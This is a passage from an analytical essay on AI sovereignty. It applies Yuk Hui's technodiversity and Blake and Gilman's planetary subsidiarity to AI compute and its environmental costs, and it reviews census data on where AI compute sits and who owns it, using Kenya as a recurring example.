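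To spread technodiversity, Hui proposes "epistemological diplomacy", in which places would exchange knowledge and ways of designing technology instead of bargaining only over trade and arms. In 2020 he expected scholars to begin it, because he thought diplomats were becoming "consumers and victims of social media". He also wanted universities to stop serving mainly as suppliers of talent to industry. The proposal includes no treaty, membership, budget or procedure for settling disputes. De Boer finds the case for planetary thinking convincing but asks how the philosophy can be put into practice, and notes that Hui admits he has not yet worked out his ideal of living with technology. In the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui calls the study "far from being complete".

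The lack of an institution matters most where force is involved. Hui acknowledges that a place that develops its own technology may also need weapons, or a stronger neighbour will crush it, as the French army crushed the Paris Commune with Prussian help. He replies that humanity will destroy itself if everyone reasons this way, and that people are able to renounce technologies. This is a good argument for disarming together, but a government that fears its neighbour needs to know why the neighbour would disarm too. Hui's answer draws on Immanuel Kant's hope that trade would lead states to restrain themselves. However, states can also use trade in AI as a weapon by imposing export controls.

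### Whether Kenya should train its own model

If the Kenyan government were considering a national language model, Hui's theory implies that it should first ask what the model would do differently. A Swahili-speaking version of Claude, trained by the usual methods on American accelerators and judged by the usual tests, would add a local culture to an unchanged technology. Hui makes this complaint about multiculturalism in general, which he says reduces culture to things like customs and cuisine and leaves the machines unchanged. The same complaint could be made about Gardels's sovereign AI zones, whose models would differ mainly in what they are allowed to output.

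Hui quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who thought there could be a "Kenyan biology" if researchers concentrated on what is unique about the country's species. In that spirit, Kenyan farmers and biologists might together design a system for recognising crop pests, using data they control. The farmers would also need a say in how it changes. Hui cites Android, Google's phone software, as a warning. Many outside programmers contributed to it when it was an open-source project, but Google decides which apps remain and which phones can install updates. Kenya could end up in a similar position with an open-weight model if it relied on a foreign developer for every new version.

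The theory gives the government a reason to be wary of a prestige project and to prefer a smaller one with a purpose of its own. It offers no guidance on whether the bookkeeper in Nairobi should keep using Claude in the meantime, or on what to do if the US government blocks the sale of accelerators. It also lacks a test for how different a technology has to be to count as technodiverse. The pest system would probably run on the same chips as every other model, and an official could easily call the Swahili chatbot technodiverse, just as companies now call their clouds sovereign.

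Hui wants localities to choose their own technology, but on de Boer's reading, leaving the megamachine requires a sovereign act. If a Kenyan county refuses a data centre that the national government wants, each can cite Hui to claim the right to decide.

### Sovereignty as a gift

Hui looks for an alternative to simply defending or abolishing sovereignty in the work of Kojin Karatani, a Japanese philosopher who explains history through modes of exchange. In the first mode, people give gifts and owe something in return. In the second, they obey a ruler who protects them, and in the third, they buy and sell. Karatani links these modes to the nation, the state and capital respectively, which support one another, so an attack on one tends to strengthen the others. He hopes for a fourth mode that would bring back the mutual obligation of gifts without tying people to a clan.

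Karatani gives the example of a country that hands its military sovereignty to the United Nations. He thinks the gift would have power of its own, because anyone who attacked the country would lose international standing, and that other countries might follow. Hui is sympathetic but doubts Karatani's optimism. In a note he calls some of its premises "seemingly mistaken", including the claim that the conditions for industrial growth, such as endless technological innovation, have been disappearing since 1990. Progress in AI has not supported that claim.

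Hui then considers whether science and technology could be the gift. He takes the idea from the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who proposed in 1800 that each state should close itself off (e-flux, *Planetarization and Heimatlosigkeit, Part 2*). Fichte thought science would still connect peoples after trade had stopped. Publishing a model's weights is perhaps the closest thing in AI to such a gift, since the developer cannot take the copies back. But most of what a country needs for AI is easy to withhold. In another note, Hui discusses a phone that Huawei launched in 2023 with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Many Chinese citizens celebrated it as a victory over American sanctions, but Hui expected it to provoke stricter ones.

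In *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, Tan argues that the problem of sovereignty returns in Hui's account. Hui describes sovereignty as having both a "totalizing tendency" and a power to shield people from outside forces, and Tan doubts that Hui can keep the protection without the totalizing tendency. Hui hopes that systems that learn from disturbances will stay open to what is foreign to them, but they may just as well absorb it. For instance, a company can train its next model on a community's knowledge and then sell the community access to the model.

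Tan also questions the gift, arguing, after the philosopher Jacques Derrida, that a gift that calls for a return is only another exchange. Her own starting point, sovereignty as pure loss, offers a government even less practical guidance, but her objection does reveal a practical gap in Karatani's example. If states handed their armies to the United Nations, someone there would have to decide when to use them, and that person or council would hold the kind of world power Hui rejects. A United Nations agency that received the world's accelerators would face the same problem, because it would have to decide who could use them.

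## Blake and Gilman's rule for matching authority to the scale of a problem

Hui leaves open which decisions belong to a town and which to something larger than a state. In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), the political scientist Jonathan Blake and the historian Nils Gilman, both of the Berggruen Institute, propose a rule for dividing them. The book is about climate change, pandemics and the loss of species, so applying the rule to AI requires steps that Blake and Gilman did not take.

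### Planetary problems, national delegates

In the podcast *Planetary Choices*, Gilman recalls that he and Blake began discussing the book in the summer of 2020, when governments were responding to the Covid-19 pandemic by closing their borders. The virus had spread from Wuhan to Europe and North America within three weeks, while the 1918 influenza took three months to get from Kansas to Europe. Scientists learned a great deal about viruses in the century between, but the political ability to contain them barely improved.

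Blake and Gilman blame the design of international institutions. Bodies such as the World Health Organization answer to their member states, so nobody in them is responsible for the planet. Blake makes the same complaint about the 2015 Paris climate talks in Tectonic's interview *Defining the Planetary with Jonathan Blake*. He also thinks "global" is the wrong word for such problems. Following the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, he uses "global" for things people send around the world on purpose, such as goods and capital, and "planetary" for things that move regardless of human intention, such as carbon, viruses and nitrogen.

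One of Blake's own examples complicates the diagnosis by showing that states can sometimes solve a planetary problem by treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and did so without any authority above them. Simon Dalby, who studies environmental security, credits the treaty's flexibility for this success in Sluga, Dalby and colleagues' *Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025), a discussion of the book. Ozone was an easier case than carbon, though, because only a few industries made the chemicals.

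### The rule and the bodies it would create

Subsidiarity is an old principle, best known from Catholic social teaching. Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026) describes a version in which responsibilities stay at the level closest to the individual and move upward only if necessary. Blake and Gilman would give each task to the smallest institution that can manage it effectively. In most federal systems, the highest level is the national government. Planetary subsidiarity adds a level above it, because Blake and Gilman think the smallest unit able to manage a planetary problem is the planet.

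Blake and Gilman sketch a system in which planetary institutions would keep the Earth habitable for humans and other species, national ones would look after development and redistribution, and local ones would fit these policies to local conditions. Under the rule, Blake expects only a few issues to move above the state, while many powers that states now hold would move down to regions, cities or even neighbourhood councils.

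Each planetary body would handle one problem, and there would be no world government. The experts at the centre of each body would answer to "new forms of democratic publics" instead of member states. Gardels's *The Third Great Decentering* describes the book's two examples, both of which would be supranational. A Planetary Atmospheric Steward would set binding targets for net greenhouse gas emissions, states would decide how to distribute the economic burden, and localities would work out the details. A Planetary Pandemics Agency would monitor places where diseases pass from animals to people, declare emergencies and tell governments when to activate their defence plans.

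The rule depends heavily on the word "effectively". Kenya can reduce emissions from its own power stations but cannot stabilise the atmosphere alone, so whether emissions are a national or a planetary task depends partly on how one describes the task.

### What the authors have said about AI

The book's introduction lists more than a dozen planetary challenges and ends with "maybe even" emerging technologies such as bioengineering and AI. Blake and Gilman have since said a little more about technology. Replying to their reviewers in the roundtable, they conceded that they could have said more about digital platforms, but they doubted that decentralised bodies without a territory could exercise effective authority. In the Tectonic interview, Blake includes data "to some extent" among the things that move around the planet outside human intentions. He also calls the technosphere, meaning everything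 people have made, a planetary force, because by some estimates it now outweighs all living things. But roads and buildings account for much of that weight, and their weight is not a reason to put them under a planetary authority.

More often, Blake and Gilman treat AI as a tool. They borrow Bratton's term "planetary sapience" for the knowledge of the Earth that satellites, sensors and computers make possible, and their climate body would use AI to process its data. In Gardels's *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, Gilman explains the uses of Google's Earth AI, which is meant to answer questions such as which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding. Sherman's *Planetary Platform Automation* (2024), a chapter in a volume that Gilman edited, argues that people must use automation to govern the Earth. None of these works proposes an AI counterpart to the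 climate and pandemic agencies.

### Water, power and carbon in four countries

The clearest link between AI and the book's subject is AI's use of electricity and water. Roewe (2026) reported on a United Nations study which found that the world's data centres together use more electricity than all but ten countries. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the environmental effects of domestic compute in the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. Of the 52 developing countries it identifies as having sovereign AI programmes, 70.6 per cent face high water risk.

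They modelled the same hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia GPUs in each country rather than measuring working data centres, and calculated its power draw from published specifications. The computing equipment draws 1.31 MW, and cooling and other overheads raise the total to 2.35 MW in the scenario they used for their main results. They estimated emissions by multiplying the cluster's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of each national grid, and water use by multiplying the computing load by an estimate of the cooling water needed per unit of load.

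The cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, 13,795 in India and 9,624 in the UAE, but only 1,964 in Kenya, where most electricity comes from geothermal, hydro and wind power. In Sweden it would emit 412 tonnes. With evaporative cooling, it would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the UAE and 13.7 million in Kenya. Immersion cooling, which submerges the chips in liquid, would cut the UAE figure by 98.3 per cent. Because these estimates rest on national averages, Syed and colleagues offer them as orders of magnitude for comparing countries, not for planning a building.

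They conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Their numbers support a weaker claim, because four chosen cases cannot establish an impossibility and the model includes no water or electricity prices. The model also gives every country the same cluster, so it cannot show how environmental damage grows as a country becomes more independent. The problem they describe in Kenya is more a shortage of compute than environmental harm.

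Blake and Gilman advise poorer countries to adapt small models. Fine-tuning on eight GPUs for a week takes about 1.7 MWh, compared with 68,850 MWh for training a frontier model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days. But the fine-tuning figure understates the total energy used, because it leaves out what someone else already spent training the model that the country adapts.

### The rule applied to a 100 MW data centre

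Suppose a company wants to build a data centre near Nairobi that draws a constant 100 MW. It would use 876,000 MWh a year. At a round figure of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, generating that electricity would emit about 350,000 tonnes, but the grid factors in Syed and colleagues' study show that a round figure is unreliable.

| Grid | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Tonnes of CO2 a year at 100 MW |
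|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20 | 17,500 |
| Oregon (hydropower) | 80 | 70,000 |
| Kenya | 95.4 | 84,000 |
| UAE | 467.5 | 410,000 |
| India | 670.1 | 587,000 |
| Bangladesh | 696.1 | 610,000 |

These totals leave out the emissions from making the chips and constructing the building. They also use each grid's average emissions rate, and the true figure for Kenya would be higher if the extra demand made the grid operator burn more oil.

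Estimating water use takes one more step, because the study reports it per kWh used by the computers, not by the whole building. If a modern data centre draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers need, about 83 MW reaches the computers, or 730,000 MWh a year. Evaporative cooling in hot climates uses 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kWh, or 1.3 to 2.2 billion litres a year. The study's Kenyan result implies a lower rate of about 1.2 litres per kWh, or roughly 880 million litres a year, enough for 24,000 people at 100 litres per person per day.

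A county could manage a data centre's water use if the water came from a source inside its borders. If the river runs on into other counties, the smallest capable unit is an authority for the whole river basin. Blake and Gilman admire the body that manages New Zealand's Whanganui River, where representatives of the river sit on the board. A county that wants the jobs may dispute the basin authority's claim. In December 2025, an Indiana county council voted on letting a data centre take over more than 1,000 acres of farmland. A resident writing in U.S. Catholic's *Excessive consumption causes harm. This includes using AI* observed that rural communities find construction jobs hard to resist, although few jobs remain once the building is running. Water use can also have effects beyond a river basin. The UAE gets 42 per cent of its drinking water from desalination, so more cooling there can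 mean more desalination, more electricity use and more emissions.

**Grid load.** No town can balance a power grid, so this task goes to the national operator and regulator. Syed and colleagues put Kenya's generating capacity at roughly 5 GW, of which the data centre would take 2 per cent around the clock. Deciding whether power goes to a data centre, a factory or villages without electricity is the sort of redistribution Blake and Gilman leave to states. Counties with the geothermal wells could still claim priority.

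**Emissions.** The rule assigns emissions to the Planetary Atmospheric Steward, which would set a limit and leave Kenya to decide whether to use part of its share on a data centre. The dispute would be over the shares. Kenya could argue that it has emitted little in the past, or that the emissions belong to the foreign customers whose queries the data centre processes. Current rules make the second claim hard to check. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eleven jurisdictions, finds that they mostly regulate facilities instead of models and focus on training instead of inference. It proposes that developers disclose how much energy a model uses to answer queries and where the computing happens.

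Cleaner power can also move the burden back to the locality. In Brazil, renewable energy projects have caused deforestation and loss of farmland, according to Latinoamérica21's *Biokleptocratic AI companies pose an existential risk*. Internet Policy Review's *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (2026) describes several companies that would prefer to avoid such conflicts by computing in orbit. Orbital computing would leave the county and the grid operator with nothing to decide, but it could add to space junk, which Blake and Gilman already list as a planetary problem.

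**Risks from the models.** If a model gives the bookkeeper bad tax advice, a Kenyan court or consumer regulator can deal with it. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, Kenya cannot contain the danger alone, since the user may live anywhere. Kenya could cut the power during training, but the company could train its next model elsewhere. For a model behind hosted access, the smallest unit able to act may be the developer's home government, as with Washington's June directive. Read literally, the rule could assign a worldwide risk to the United States, although most of the people at risk have no vote there. Blake and Gilman would presumably object, but the word "effectively" does not rule it out. With open-weight models, an authority of any size would have to act before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

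### AI as a global commons

Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of division in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* and argue that the world should govern AI as a global commons. They sort its risks into social, planetary and safety domains, which they say feed into one another and share root causes, such as the pursuit of monopoly power over AI. They conclude that regulators should coordinate across all three, using data, energy and compute as the points of control. They also want limits on AI agents and incentives for social media algorithms that reduce polarisation.

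In economics, a common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of and that each user depletes, such as a fishing ground. The atmosphere and many aquifers fit this definition. Accelerators do not, because their owners can easily refuse customers. Open-weight models do not fit either, because although they are hard to withhold, copying one leaves no less for anyone else. So calling most of AI a "commons" is a proposal about who should control it, not a description of how it works. Societies can decide to share things that an owner could keep others from using, but they need a reason. For carbon, the reason is that everyone's emissions fill the same atmosphere, whereas for chips it has to come from an argument about fairness or danger.

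The proposal exposes a weakness in single-issue bodies. A climate agency would consider the Nairobi data centre's 84,000 tonnes, and a pandemic agency might consider the information about viruses that its models could provide, but neither could weigh the two against each other or against the benefits. An agency with that power would have a very broad remit, closer to the general world authority that Blake and Gilman want to avoid. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, including Creutzig, 2025) makes a less demanding proposal, that planetary stability should guide how people develop and use AI.

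### Who decides how large a problem is

Each assignment in the Nairobi example required someone to judge how far a problem reaches. Dalby calls scale "a contested political formulation". He points out that local control can serve property developers and petty tyrants, and that matters such as airline safety may have no natural scale. Blake and Gilman reply that a local institution's failure to govern well would justify moving its authority to a larger one. They do not settle who would declare the failure. A larger body would be deciding whether to expand its own authority, and a smaller one would rarely admit that it had failed. The EU, which has subsidiarity in its treaties, lets national parliaments object to draft laws and has its court make the final decision, and a planetary system of subsidiarity would need some equivalent.

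Blake and Gilman want to give each agency "just enough authority" for its problem. The historian Julia Nordblad doubts that anyone could judge that amount accurately. In *Governing the Miracle*, Nordblad (2025) argues that the rule assumes we know how a problem works and where its boundaries lie. She gives the counterexample of Biosphere 2, a sealed miniature Earth in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell from 21 to 14 per cent and all the pollinators died out. Blake and Gilman treat ignorance as a reason for more research, whereas Nordblad would build in precaution and margins of safety.

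Her objection is stronger for AI than for carbon, because an agency can set a carbon target in tonnes, while AI risk has no agreed unit. Regulators can count the compute that goes into a model, but that doesn't measure harm.

### Experts and voters

In the roundtable, Sabine Selchow of the European University Institute quotes Blake and Gilman's description of their plan as an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy". Blake answers in the Tectonic interview that planetary institutions would need democratic legitimacy, and that the alternative, anarchy among states, is not democratic either. Kenyans might agree, but a panel of experts could ignore them as easily as Washington can. The interviewer also reminds Blake that about two thirds of Swiss voters had recently rejected a constitutional amendment to keep their country within planetary boundaries.

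Gardels cites a precedent from the United States around 1900, when reformers created expert commissions to regulate railways and banks while giving citizens referendums and the power to recall officials. He concedes that direct democracy would be unworkable for the whole planet, so a planetary version of this model would have the experts without these checks on them.

AI makes the experts' position more awkward, because companies own many of the tools they use. Google makes Earth AI, Microsoft makes Aurora, and Nvidia sells AI weather prediction. Halpern (2026), in *A Government of Agents*, criticises platforms of this kind for treating politics as "a matter of automated bureaucracy". A planetary agency that depended on these companies' tools might hesitate to restrict their data centres. Nordblad complains that the book says little about global capital or inequality. She asks what interests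 a plan from a billionaire's institute can challenge, though she accepts that private funding does not discredit an argument. The lack of attention to capital matters more for AI than for the carbon cycle, because a handful of companies own most of what an authority would have to govern.

### Why states would hand over power

Blake does not expect states to accept limits from a higher authority soon, and speaks of decades or even centuries. A state can gain by accepting a limit if its rivals accept it too, which helps explain the success of efforts to protect the ozone layer. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors and cameras monitor nuclear material, as proof that a body without an army can work across borders. But states agreed to those inspections, so the example shows only that they will tolerate monitoring, not that they would obey an order to cut emissions.

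The bargain over AI would be harder to strike than one over climate. A warmer climate harms every country, including the largest emitters, but the United States benefits from deciding who may use American models, and Kenya has little to offer it in exchange for giving up that control. Gardels adds that people would have to share a worldview before they accepted a higher authority as legitimate, and he admits that climate and pandemics are among the subjects that divide people most.

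### Whether AI is planetary in the way that climate is

No government can stop the carbon cycle by giving a company an order. Blake's test also classes most AI infrastructure as global rather than planetary, because people intend nearly every movement of chips and model weights.

AI can still have effects its owners don't intend. Emissions are already one example, and a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help would be another. The pathogen would then be the planetary problem, and Blake and Gilman propose an agency for it. They want the agency to act before people fall ill, by watching livestock farms and the wildlife trade. By the same reasoning, it could ask to inspect models that could help design a virus, but it would have no reason to inspect a bookkeeper's accounting program.

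## Where AI compute is and who controls it

How much of the world's compute each state controls depends on what one counts. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's "compute sovereignty", its control over the compute it relies on, into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators inside them.

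A government has a different power at each of the three levels. A data centre on its soil depends on its permits and electricity, whoever the owner is. If the owner is a domestic company, no foreign government can reach the data centre by giving orders to the owner's headquarters. A domestic chip vendor would protect the country from a foreign ban on sales of new accelerators. The third level is based on who sells a chip rather than who makes it, so Nvidia's Taiwanese-made accelerators count as American. The United States is very strong on all three levels but would still lose most of its supply of new chips if Taiwan's factories stopped.

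### A census of nine cloud providers

Companies often keep secret where their accelerators are, but cloud providers have to tell customers which chips they can rent in each cloud region. Hawkins and colleagues therefore went through the customer websites of nine providers at the end of 2024: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Together the nine have about 70 per cent of the global market for public cloud services, which any paying customer can use. The European companies are small globally, but European governments want to support them as part of their sovereignty policies.

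The nine providers had 225 cloud regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. They offered accelerators in 132 of these regions, across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had only chips for inference. Brazil was the only South American country with any of these accelerators, and South Africa was the only African one.

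The United States hosted 26 of the 132 regions, China 22, the EU 27 and the rest of the world 57. Ownership was much more concentrated. A 2025 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that American companies operated 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The American companies operated 63 regions outside the United States and the Chinese companies 19 outside China, so domestic companies operated nearly all the regions in those two countries. In the EU, American or Chinese companies must have operated at least 21 of the 27 regions, because European companies operated only six anywhere.

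Most of the accelerators came from Nvidia. Even the Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in 16 of their 19 regions abroad, which they bought before the US government restricted sales. American and Chinese cloud companies have since put more money into designing their own accelerators.

If compute sovereignty requires both a domestic location and a domestic provider, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had it. This result partly reflects which nine providers the census covered. None was Indian, Korean or African, so India, South Korea and South Africa would have scored zero on ownership whatever their own companies had built. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. Cassava, founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, was preparing in 2025 to open one of Africa's most advanced data centres, with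 hundreds of Nvidia chips. The census would not have counted it, although Cassava itself expected to meet only 10 to 20 per cent of the region's demand.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The same three researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, had conducted a simpler census in October 2023, covering only the American and Chinese providers and only the first level. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) reports 187 cloud regions, of which 101 offered Nvidia GPUs, and sorts countries by the best chip available in each. The H100, launched in 2023, was the most powerful for training at the time. The A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017.

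- **Compute North:** the United States, China and 15 others, including France, India and Japan, had A100s or H100s. A government in this group could require an audit of a model's data and algorithms before a company trains it on local machines.
- **Compute South:** 13 countries, including Argentina, Indonesia and South Africa, had only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for inference. Their governments could influence which models companies run locally, but had little say over how anyone develops them.
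- **Compute Desert:** all remaining countries, including Kenya, had no public cloud GPUs from these providers. They depended on services that companies both developed and ran abroad.

The terms "Compute North" and "Compute South" refer to the Global North and South, and the groups mostly match, although India is in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South. The boundaries move as chips age. In 2023 the researchers found V100s in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but a year later they listed only Brazil. Whether the providers had removed the old chips or the researchers had stopped counting them, a country has to keep getting new chips to stay in its group.

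Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were in the United States. Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil had none. One possible reason is that new chips reach American data centres first, because Nvidia has its strongest sales network there, and spread to other countries later. Another is that the first large group of AI developers was American, so cloud companies put their training machines near them. Developers elsewhere could send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance, so the companies had no reason to build the same machines in other countries. Inference is different, since people who talk to a voice assistant notice the delay if the server is far away. The gap should narrow with time if the first explanation is right, but could last if the second is.

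Distance can be a burden for developers too. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents compute outside Africa. Its employees do much of their work in the morning because data moves faster while most American programmers are asleep.

### A country with ten regions

Suppose a country has ten cloud regions with accelerators. American companies own six, Chinese companies own two and domestic companies own two, and all the accelerators come from American vendors. The country scores 10 of 10 on territory, 2 of 10 on ownership and 0 of 10 on chips.

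Hawkins and colleagues say that the most relevant level depends on a government's aims. If this government wants its hospitals' AI systems to run inside the country, all ten regions meet that aim. If it wants the hospitals to keep working after a dispute with the United States, it can rely on at most four regions: the two domestic ones and the two Chinese ones. If it wants to double its capacity over the next five years, it cannot be sure of any region, because each new accelerator must come from an American vendor whose exports the US government can restrict.

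Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because a perfect score on territory does not make up for a lack of chips. The total, 12 out of 30, would make the country look 40 per cent sovereign. The ownership score also does not show how ownership is divided among foreign countries. If American companies owned all eight foreign-owned regions instead of six, the country would still score 2 out of 10, but an order from Washington could close all eight.

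The regions may also differ in size. If each American-owned region has 50,000 accelerators, each Chinese-owned region 4,000 and each domestic region 1,000, domestic companies own 20 per cent of the regions but only 0.6 per cent of the country's accelerators (2,000 of 310,000).

### Capacity in 2026

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 per cent in the EU, although the EU had one more cloud region with accelerators. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea all belonged to the Compute North in 2023, and South Korea had four regions with GPUs, but none of the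 three has a major concentration of AI chips publicly known to be operating.

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed recent estimates of where AI compute is and who owns it. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to place 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) infers ownership from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their maximum speed at a simple kind of arithmetic. This is only a rough guide to real performance, which also depends on the task.

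| | Share of cloud regions, by location | Share of AI compute, by location | Share of cloud regions, by provider | Share of AI compute, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 72–75% | 66% | over 70% |
| China | 17% | about 10% | 30% | just over 5% |
| EU | 20% | under 5% | 5% (all Europe) | no separate estimate |

The region shares come from the census at the end of 2024, and the ownership estimates are for the end of 2025. The American figure in the last column covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs.

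China's two compute shares differ partly because one measures where compute is located and the other measures who owns it. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's share implies a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, so including smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share to about 8 per cent at the median estimate and about 12 per cent at the top of the range. China may also have compute that nobody outside the country has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese capacity as lower bounds because so little information is public. Still, the missing compute would have to be many times the highest smuggling estimate for China to match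 the United States.

These figures give a different result from the census at the first two levels. China looks like a second superpower in the census, with almost a third of the world's AI cloud regions, but it is a distant second when measured by capacity. This qualifies Bratton's account of rival American and Chinese stacks, because China may have something in every layer but has far less of the hardware that AI needs.

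At the third level, the new figures mostly confirm the old ones. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused. This has made China more independent in chips but left it with fewer of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips, which its accelerators need in large quantities.

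Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American companies' combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Of the two explanations from 2024, this favours the view that an early lead sustains itself. If advanced chips were simply slow to spread, the share should have begun to fall. The evidence is not conclusive, because American companies can install their chips abroad and export controls have held China back.

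Any count of this kind soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales are now about six times what they were when Hawkins and colleagues took their census, and most of the compute in use today did not exist then.

### Clusters outside the public cloud

Both censuses left out private clusters, which companies build mainly for their own use. SpaceX, which owns the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was not among the nine providers, and neither was Meta. The omission is serious because such sites are so large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and supplies its computers with 170 MW of power, more than the entire data centre imagined near Nairobi. The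 Huawei site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The 2023 census also left out government machines. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has 11,912 accelerators from the American company AMD and belongs to a joint venture of European governments. Finland's only cloud region in the census had no GPUs, so the country was classified as part of the Compute Desert. Yet a researcher there with time on LUMI had access to more compute than a cloud customer in many Compute South countries.

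Military clusters are harder to count because governments have good reason to hide them. The census leaves them out, so its figures are probably least reliable for the United States and China, which can afford the most secret compute. The omission is unlikely to matter much for Kenya.

### Owners, operators and users

The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the operators of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. The projects were in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total, though some were still only planned.

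American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total value because they tended to be the expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of the total value, and those run by domestic companies 11 per cent. The researchers had searched specifically for "sovereign" compute projects, so one might have expected a larger domestic share.

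The largest gap in the data is that projects making up 36 per cent of the investment value had no known operator. Without those projects, the American share rises to 75 per cent and the domestic share to about 17 per cent. The true figures could be quite different, because a government may choose an operator only after announcing a project. Richardson and colleagues also had little information about China and used investment value as a stand-in for computing power, which is misleading where land or labour is unusually expensive.

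Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that the United States hosts 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, about 76 per cent of the world's total is either in the United States or run by an American company. This figure measures possible American influence, and the researchers warn that a legal claim over a data centre does not amount to control of it. Control also depends on whether the company cooperates and on what the host country does.

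Their definition of an operator covers both companies that run a building and companies that provide cloud services from it. A firm that only manages the building can turn off the cooling, but it usually cannot decide which customers may use a model. In the ten-region example, one of the domestic companies might own its data centre and pay an American cloud company to run the software. The country would still score 2 of 10 on ownership, even though the American company could stop the service in one of those two regions.

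Governments have begun to treat the location of AI compute and control over it as separate matters. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many now insist on full operational control of their clouds, and some also insist on majority local ownership. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* argues that the "sovereign" products American companies sell to governments often leave their countries dependent in a different way.

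A third company may use the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from other firms, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX owns. Anthropic and SpaceX are both American, so distinguishing the user from the owner does not change a count by nationality. It would if a Chinese developer rented accelerators from a provider in Malaysia. The compute would count as Malaysian at the first level, and a count of Chinese-owned chips would miss it, but a Chinese company would decide what to train on it.

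### Where companies build next

The location of compute could change faster than its ownership. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW AI data centre and estimated what it would be worth over twelve years in each of ten countries. The model included the costs of chips, construction and electricity, taxes, and the time from project approval to the first running chips. Speed mattered most. In the United States, a year's delay would reduce the data centre's total value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

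A typical project takes an estimated 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirates and the United States take the top two places in the model's ranking, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The Emirates had no public cloud GPUs in the 2023 census, so a country can move from the Compute Desert to the top of such a ranking within three years. However, the baseline excludes the recent war with Iran, and a long conflict could drop the Emirates to sixth.

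The model uses mainly public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the patterns more than any single number. They use it to argue for a coalition of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together. The model shows where a data centre would earn the most but provides little information about who would own it. If Germany shortened its permit process and Microsoft responded by filling a new site with Nvidia chips, Germany would gain at the first level but not at the other two.

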